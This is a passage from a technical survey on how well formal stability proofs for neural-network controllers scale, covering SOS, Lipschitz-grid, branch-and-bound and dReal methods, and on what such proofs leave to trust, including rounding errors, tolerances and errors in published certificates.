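For the Pendubot, a two-link robot arm with four states, the method reduces the Gram matrix from 495 rows to 70 and the time from 218 seconds to 0.33. But the reported 118 samples seem too few. V has degree six and the dynamics have degree three, so a matrix with 70 rows corresponds to polynomials of degree eight, which have 495 coefficients in four variables. Symmetry could remove the odd-degree terms, but 295 coefficients would remain. Unless the program uses some further structure, agreement at 118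 points doesn't guarantee agreement on the whole surface. Comparing both sides at new random points would be a quick test.

The paper's largest system has 29 states, and Shen's thesis reports 32. These numbers probably include the sines and cosines that replace angles. For a cart carrying a pole with N links, the thesis uses the cart's position, N sines, N cosines and N + 1 velocities, or 3N + 2 variables in total. That gives 29 variables for nine links and 32 for ten. Such a cart has 2N + 2 physical states, which is always an even number, so 29 can't be its physical count. With nine and ten links, the physical counts would be 20 and 22.

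That is still far beyond the usual range. The sampling method also avoids expanding the equations of motion, because it leaves the accelerations implicit and solves for them numerically at each sample. When Shen tried a third-order Taylor expansion, one algebra program failed at four links and another at five. But the sampling method needs V as an input, and a poor V limits the certified region however quickly the program runs.

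### One variable for every neuron

Every neuron adds a variable to an SOS proof, so a proof for a two-state plant and a controller with two layers of 64 neurons needs 130 variables. At degree four, the Gram matrix has 8,646 rows and the solver must match about 12.8 million coefficients, compared with six rows and 15 coefficients for the two states alone.

Sparsity helps more with deep, narrow networks than with wide ones. For a three-state plant and a controller with five layers of five neurons, the size that Newton and Papachristodoulou certified, the full Gram matrix at degree four would have 435 rows. Grouping neighbouring layers replaces it with four matrices of 105 rows each. Every group must include the plant's state, because feedback connects the last layer back to the first. A network with only two layers of 64 neurons can't be split this way, since every neuron in one layer affects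 every neuron in the next.

A degree-two proof would need only 131 rows for the 130 variables. This is why methods based on quadratic constraints can handle larger networks, but they have to approximate a cubic plant.

### Counting grid cells

A Lipschitz grid is hard to scale because of the number of samples it needs. Each sample requires one evaluation of the closed loop, and a network with twice as many weights takes about twice as long to evaluate. The method has no matrix that grows with the polynomial degree or the number of neurons.

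Suppose F is at least m on a cube of side s and has Lipschitz constant L. For cells of width w, the margin condition is Lw√n/2 < m, so w must be less than 2m/(L√n). The number of cells is therefore about

(sL√n / 2m)ⁿ.

For a cube from −1 to 1 in every state with m = 0.05 and L = 1, this is (20√n)ⁿ:

| States | Cells |
|---|---|
| 2 | 800 |
| 4 | 2.6 million |
| 6 | 13.8 billion |
| 12 | 1.2 × 10²² |

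At 100 million evaluations per second, a six-state system takes a little over two minutes and a twelve-state system takes almost four million years. These times assume an L/m of 20, which is optimistic. In the one-state example, L/m was 113 between 0.1 and 0.9, and at that ratio a six-state system would take about 51 days.

Second-derivative bounds can roughly halve the exponent, which helped Wei and colleagues reach an eight-state robot arm. Halving the exponent still leaves exponential growth.

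### Branch-and-bound in discrete time

In the worst case, the number of boxes in branch-and-bound also grows exponentially with the number of states. Halving every side of a box produces 4 smaller boxes for a system with two states, 64 with six and 256 with eight. Adaptive splitting avoids this wherever the first bound is good enough, so the number of boxes depends heavily on the problem.

In branch-and-bound verification, adding neurons increases the computation less than adding dimensions to the region. Passing a bound through a layer of w neurons takes about w² multiplications, or w³ if every neuron's input range needs its own pass, so doubling the width multiplies the work per box by at most about eight. A wider network may also loosen the bounds, which leads to more splitting, but it adds no dimensions to the region.

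Yang and colleagues report these times for controllers they trained themselves:

| System | Dimensions | Neurons in controller and observer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, angle measured | 4 | 40 | 94 s |
| Quadrotor, full state | 6 | 16 | 1.1 h |
| Quadrotor, lidar | 8 | 32 | 8.9 h |

All three use a quadratic V. The networks are tiny, so these results show how the verifier handles more dimensions but don't test it on large networks. The six-state check covers a larger region, with positions up to 0.75 m from the target and tilts up to 90 degrees. The lidar check allows heights within 0.1 m of the target, tilts up to 36 degrees and an error of 0.05 m in the estimated height. Checking a region as large as the six-state one would probably have taken much longer in eight dimensions.

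Scaling depends on the dimension of the box being checked, which can exceed the number of plant states. Four of the lidar quadrotor's eight dimensions are estimation errors. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues test contraction by comparing each state with a nearby one, which also doubles the dimension. Proving robustness adds a dimension for every disturbance.

Yang and colleagues also compared α,β-CROWN with another group's mixed-integer verifier on larger systems. For a four-state cart-pole, α,β-CROWN took 129 seconds and the mixed-integer verifier took 448. For a six-state aircraft, they took 217 and 1,935 seconds, but neither run proved stability because both left out 47% of the box. The other group's code was meant to leave out only states where all six coordinates were within 0.1 of the equilibrium, but it left out every state where any one coordinate was. Yang and colleagues copied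 this mistake to keep the comparison fair. When they tried the corrected code, it couldn't complete the training for this aircraft.

### Why continuous time is harder

A continuous-time proof has to bound

V′ = (∂V/∂x₁)f₁ + … + (∂V/∂xₙ)fₙ,

and each product adds looseness to the linear bounds. If each term has an error of about cw² on a box of width w, the total is ncw². Going from two states to six triples the error, so each side of a box has to be √3 times shorter to compensate. In six dimensions, this means 27 times as many boxes, on top of the usual growth with dimension.

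A network V adds further products through the chain rule, which a quadratic V avoids because its gradient is linear.

Li and colleagues needed 76,443 seconds, about 21 hours, to verify a continuous-time cart-pole, for which the solver dReal returned no answer. Their time is almost 600 times the 129 seconds for the discrete-time cart-pole, but the ratio doesn't measure the effect of continuous time alone. Their certified region has an average volume of 306, compared with about 0.02 when they ran the other group's training method, and the controllers and Lyapunov functions differ too.

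The invariance proof for the six-state quadrotor requires V to decrease only where V is between 0.2 and 0.20001, a thin shell around the set V ≤ 0.2, but it still took 209,504 seconds (about 58 hours). For the twelve-state quadrotor, the only evidence is simulated trajectories.

### The cost of approaching the edge

A proof also becomes harder as its region approaches the edge of the region of attraction. Suppose V fits the region of attraction so well that V′ is zero along the whole edge, and the proof stops a distance r short of that edge. Near where the proof stops, a box much wider than r usually extends past the edge, where the inequality fails. The number of boxes needed there therefore grows roughly as 1/rⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of states. Reducing r to a tenth takes about ten times as many boxes with two states, 1,000 times as many with four and 100,000 times as many with six.

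A less accurate V can be easier to check. For the Van der Pol oscillator, the quadratic V from earlier reaches its limit at isolated states, so only the boxes near those states need to be tiny. Improving V can therefore enlarge the certified region, but checking the last part of it can take much more computation.

An SOS program has the same size at every level ρ, but the solver can run out of numerical precision. In the one-state identity, the remaining term is 2(1 − ρ)x², so once 1 − ρ is as small as the solver's tolerance, the solver cannot reliably distinguish a valid proof from a failed one. A more complicated system may also need higher-degree multipliers, which enlarge the Gram matrix.

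### The largest proved cases

The table lists the largest case that the cited papers prove with each method. The number of states alone can be a misleading measure of scale. In Liu and colleagues' ten-state system, each equation involves at most three states, so dReal never has to search all ten dimensions together. According to Li and colleagues, Yang and colleagues' proofs also leave out a small box around the equilibrium.

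| Method | Authors | Largest case | What they proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOS, V given | Shen and Tedrake | 29 variables, probably 20 physical states (32 variables in Shen's thesis) | a sublevel set of V lies in the region of attraction, with probability one if the samples are sufficient |
| SOS, V searched for | Shen | 16 states in three subsystems | the equilibrium is stable |
| SOS, neural controller | Newton and Papachristodoulou | 3 states, 25 tanh neurons | a sublevel set of a quadratic V lies in the region of attraction |
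| Samples with a Lipschitz bound | Hsieh and colleagues | 3 states | V falls, if the assumed Lipschitz bound is correct |
| Jacobian bounds | Liu and colleagues | 10 weakly coupled states | no trajectory leaves a cube of half-width 2.5 |
| Second-derivative bounds | Wei and colleagues | 8-state robot arm | V falls outside a ball around the equilibrium, to within a tolerance that may hide a slight rise |
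| Direct check with dReal | Liu and colleagues | the same 10 states | no trajectory leaves a cube of half-width 5 |
| Linear bounds, discrete time | Yang and colleagues | lidar quadrotor, 4 states and 4 estimation errors | V falls and no trajectory leaves the certified set, except that the check omits a small box around the equilibrium |
| Linear bounds, continuous time | Li and colleagues | 4-state cart-pole | every trajectory from the certified region reaches a small set around the equilibrium |
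| Linear bounds, continuous time, invariance only | Li and colleagues | 6-state quadrotor | no trajectory leaves the set V ≤ 0.2 |

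## What the proofs leave to trust

Each case in that table depends on a program that reported success. The result can still be wrong because computers round numbers, most checks leave out some states, and the program may check a different claim from the one in the paper.

### Making an SOS proof exact

An SOS solver works in rounded arithmetic, so the matrix it returns matches the polynomial only approximately. In the earlier example from Parrilo and Lall, p = 2x⁴ + 2x³y − x²y² + 5y⁴, the Gram matrix must satisfy q₃₃ + 2q₁₂ = −1. If the solver returns q₁₂ = −1.00002 and q₃₃ = 1.00007, with the other entries correct, the left side equals −0.99997. The squares then add up to a slightly different polynomial, so the result isn't yet a proof about p.

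Here the error of 0.00003 is easy to correct. Three matrix entries contribute to the x²y² term, namely q₃₃ and the two copies of q₁₂ on either side of the diagonal. Subtracting 0.00001 from each gives q₁₂ = −1.00003 and q₃₃ = 1.00006, which satisfy the equation exactly. *Certified bounds on optimization problems in quantum theory* (2025) notes that a correction of this kind can produce a negative eigenvalue, but the smallest eigenvalue here is about 0.32, so this change is too small to do that.

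Peyrl and Parrilo turned this idea into a general method in 2008. It rounds the solver's matrix to fractions, corrects it in exact arithmetic so that every coefficient matches, and factors it exactly to confirm that no eigenvalue is negative. Let m be the smallest eigenvalue of the solver's matrix and d its distance from the matrices that match the coefficients. According to *Sums of squares in Macaulay2* (2018), the corrected matrix has no negative eigenvalue if rounding moves the solver's matrix by less than √(m² − d²). In the example, two decimal places are enough.

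Some errors can't be absorbed because the polynomial is not a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2x + 0.99999999 equals −10⁻⁸ at x = 1, so it can't be a sum of squares, but a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ may accept it because it is so close to (x − 1)². A check in exact arithmetic catches the mistake because the only Gram matrix that matches the coefficients has a negative eigenvalue.

Rounding can also invalidate a valid proof. If a polynomial is zero at some state where the monomial vector z is not, every valid Gram matrix has a zero eigenvalue, and the slightest error can make that eigenvalue negative. *Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules* (2026) describes how to avoid this by finding the directions that must have a zero eigenvalue and removing them before rounding. Because −V′ is zero at the equilibrium, stability proofs often do this by leaving the constant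 1 out of z, as in the proof for Krstić's system.

Otherwise, it helps to prove a slightly weaker claim. In the one-state example with the multiplier ax², only a = 2 works at ρ = 1, but any a from 2 to 2.02 works at ρ = 0.99. *Sum-of-Squares proofs of logarithmic Sobolev inequalities on finite Markov chains* (2021) creates this slack by first solving a slightly stronger problem. *On Exact Reznick, Hilbert-Artin and Putinar's Representations* (2018) cites Peyrl and Parrilo's proof that their method succeeds, given enough precision, for every polynomial in the interior of the set of sums of squares.

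*Exact Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Sums-Of-Squares Representation* (2011) applies rational recovery to safety certificates, rounding the coefficients of the certificate as well as the Gram matrices, so anyone can recheck the proof without the solver. *Sum-of-squares certificates for symmetric polynomials on the hypercube* (2026), a paper from pure mathematics, includes its rational matrices and a short script that compares the coefficients exactly. Control papers could do the same. The sequential SOS run that met its constraint only to within 0.000015 needs rational recovery and an exact check before it counts as a proof.

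### Rounding errors and tolerances in branch-and-bound

A branch-and-bound verifier computes its bounds in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes out as 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The result also depends on the order of operations, which a graphics processor may change from run to run.

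Rounding does the most harm near the equilibrium. Yang and colleagues' neural V contains |φ(x) − φ(0)|, where φ is a network. If φ(0) = 1, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so rounding can change a true difference of 10⁻⁶ by several percent, which could hide a small rise in V.

The standard protection is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász and colleagues say that sound bound-propagation methods account for rounding and correctly enclose the exact network's output. But *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) reports that someone who can alter a network could use rounding errors to make CROWN, the bound-propagation method behind α,β-CROWN, give wrong results. If nobody has tampered with the network, a proof could be false only if a bound were within rounding error of zero, so requiring a larger margin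 is a sensible precaution.

A correct proof about a network in exact arithmetic may not cover the controller on the vehicle, because the vehicle's computer rounds its calculations. Szász and colleagues show that an attacker can design a network that behaves well in exact arithmetic but differently once deployed. In an honestly trained network, rounding should cause only a small error in the control input u, which a disturbance bound can cover.

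Verifiers also use deliberate tolerances, and some of these can let an unstable system pass. dReal's tolerance can produce false counterexamples, but if dReal rules out every box, the inequality holds exactly. A simplified condition in the tutorial by Li and colleagues accepts V(x⁺) − V(x) < ε for a small ε. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and V = x², the unstable closed loop x⁺ = 1.0001x satisfies this condition wherever |x| < 0.07.

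The tutorial's code is safer because it also requires a 10% decrease, so a pass means that

V(x⁺) < 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶.

V therefore falls whenever it is above 10⁻⁵, the level at which the 10% decrease equals the tolerance. If the sublevel set also lies inside the box, trajectories that start in the set provably end up near the equilibrium, though they may not converge to it.

### Closing the gap around the equilibrium

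Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, work out what a proof still guarantees if it leaves out a small ball around the equilibrium. They require V to fall by at least ζ > 0 per step outside the ball. A trajectory from x₀ must then enter the ball within about V(x₀)/ζ steps, or V would become negative. It may leave again, but Lipschitz constants limit how far a single step can carry it, so from then on it stays within a larger set. That set can be much larger than the ball. If V and the plant each have Lipschitz constant 1, the controller has constant 10 and the ball has radius 0.1, the theorem guarantees only V ≤ 1.

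For continuous time, Li and colleagues leave out the sublevel set V ≤ c₁ instead of a ball, and check the band c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂ described earlier. No trajectory can leave V ≤ c₂ or V ≤ c₁, because V is falling at both levels and the velocity points inwards at the box's surface. The band is closed and bounded, so V falls there at a rate of at least some δ > 0, and every trajectory reaches V ≤ c₁ within time (c₂ − c₁)/δ.

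V must decrease throughout the band c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂, including the inner edge V = c₁, which the theorem in the 2025 paper leaves out. For x′ = 1 − x, V = x² and c₁ = 1, V decreases at every x above 1, but a trajectory that starts above 1 never reaches 1. The 2026 tutorial avoids this problem by requiring V′ ≤ −κV, which also limits the time to reach the inner edge to ln(c₂/c₁)/κ.

Inside the small set, the state could still circle the equilibrium or settle somewhere else. A local linear analysis can rule this out. Write the closed loop as x′ = Ax + r(x), where A is the Jacobian at the equilibrium and r is the remainder, and solve AᵀP + PA = −I. Then W = xᵀPx satisfies

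W′ = −‖x‖² + 2xᵀPr(x).

If r shrinks at least as fast as ‖x‖², the first term dominates close to the equilibrium, and a bound on r shows how far this holds. For the Van der Pol oscillator, W is the quadratic function 1.5x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂² used earlier, and r has size x₁²|x₂|, which is at most 0.385‖x‖³. The largest eigenvalue of P is 1.81, so

W′ ≤ −‖x‖²(1 − 1.40‖x‖²).

W therefore falls whenever 0 < ‖x‖ < 0.84, and every trajectory that starts with W ≤ 0.48 converges. SOS programming certified this W up to 2.3, but even the rough estimate of 0.48 covers the hole that verifiers usually leave around the origin. If the hole is the square from −0.1 to 0.1, for instance, W is below 0.04 everywhere in it, so any trajectory that enters the square converges.

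This analysis requires a Jacobian at the equilibrium. A ReLU controller with a kink there has several linear pieces instead, and the same W must decrease along trajectories for every piece.

### Lipschitz constants from equations and from data

A Lipschitz constant derived from the equations holds for every pair of states. The usual estimate from data is the largest value of |F(x) − F(y)|/‖x − y‖ among sampled pairs. This estimate can never exceed the true constant, so any error is an underestimate, which is unsafe. In the one-state example, samples of F at 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 give an estimate of 1.53, while the true constant on that interval is 2.232.

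More samples improve the estimate of the Lipschitz constant, but they don't prove that it is an upper bound. Suppose F is constant on the interval from −1 to 1 except for a dip 0.001 wide. With 1,000 random samples, there is a 61% chance that none lands in the dip, which would make the estimated Lipschitz constant zero.

A weaker, statistical guarantee is possible. If 10,000 new random pairs all satisfy the estimate, we have 99.9% confidence that at most 0.07% of such pairs violate it. But the grid argument needs the bound to hold for every pair, so it requires a further assumption, such as a physical limit on how sharply the plant can respond.

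The confidence level in Mulagaleti and Del Prete's barrier check does not include the chance that an estimated constant is too low, so that risk is additional.

### Errors in published certificates

Wu and colleagues claimed the first automated method to return a provably stable controller for the six-state PVTOL aircraft. The claim depended on the check mentioned earlier, in which Yang and colleagues found the coding mistake that left out 47% of the box instead of one millionth of it. The checked states formed 64 separate boxes, one in each corner, so a trajectory left the checked region as soon as any one coordinate came within 0.1 of zero.

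Wu and colleagues corrected the code in a release dated 29 December 2023, but Yang and colleagues could not complete the training with that version. The corrected code therefore doesn't support the original claim, though this doesn't show that no certificate exists.

Li and colleagues describe a different mistake in two continuous-time methods. A Lyapunov proof of convergence to the origin requires the controller to hold the plant there. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) includes a vehicle that must keep steering to stay on its path, but the released code forces the steering input to zero at the origin. In *Actor-Critic Physics-Informed Neural Lyapunov Control* (Wang and Fazlyab, 2024), the input at the origin should be zero, but the released controllers apply 0.3733 for a double integrator and −0.0633 for a Van der Pol oscillator.

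In each case, a trajectory that starts at the origin moves away from it, so V rises from zero. A check that leaves out a neighbourhood of the origin can miss this. The controllers may still bring the state close to the target, but the claim that it converges to the origin is false.

The critics in both cases were promoting competing methods, so independent confirmation matters. Wu and colleagues' correction supports the first criticism. For the second, an open issue on the public tracker for Chang and colleagues' code describes the same mistake, and anyone can test Wang and Fazlyab's controllers by evaluating them once at the origin.

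Exact arithmetic would not have prevented any of these errors. As in the dispute over ReLU derivatives, the calculations may have been correct, but the program checked the wrong statement. Publishing the controller, V and the exact region checked lets another group formulate the claim independently and test it with a different verifier.

### When the plant differs from its model

All three approaches prove something about a model, and the real plant will differ from it. One remedy is to add an unknown disturbance w to the model and prove the inequality for every w within a stated bound, as Wei and colleagues do with their robust Lyapunov functions. For discrete time, the tutorial by Li and colleagues requires

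V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + D,

where D limits how much the disturbance can add to V in one step. If D/κ ≤ ρ and the next state stays in the box, no trajectory leaves the sublevel set V ≤ ρ. This is the same inequality as the one with the 10⁻⁶ tolerance, so trajectories again approach a small set around the equilibrium, here V ≤ D/κ.

In the one-state example, suppose x′ = −x + x³ + w with |w| ≤ 0.1. V = x² falls whenever |x| − |x|³ > 0.1, which holds for |x| from about 0.102 to 0.945. So every trajectory that starts within 0.945 of the origin ends up within about 0.102 of it. If the bound on w exceeds 0.385, V is not guaranteed to fall anywhere, and a constant disturbance of that size can push the state from the origin past 1.

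Knowing the form of the error gives a better result. If only the coefficient of x³ is uncertain, and it lies between 0.9 and 1.1, then V′ ≤ −2x²(1 − 1.1x²), and every trajectory from |x| < 0.953 still converges to the origin. Treating the same error as an arbitrary disturbance would no longer prove convergence, because such a disturbance need not vanish at the equilibrium.

A disturbance bound needs evidence, and if engineers estimate it from measurements, the guarantee again holds only with some stated confidence. The model can also be wrong about timing. The continuous-time proof for u = −2x assumes that the controller reacts instantly, but a digital controller measures the state at intervals of T and holds its input constant in between. Near the origin, each interval then multiplies the one-state plant's state by 2 − e^T. If T is greater than ln 3, or about 1.1 time units, this factor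 is below −1 and the state alternates in sign and grows, even though the continuous-time proof is correct.
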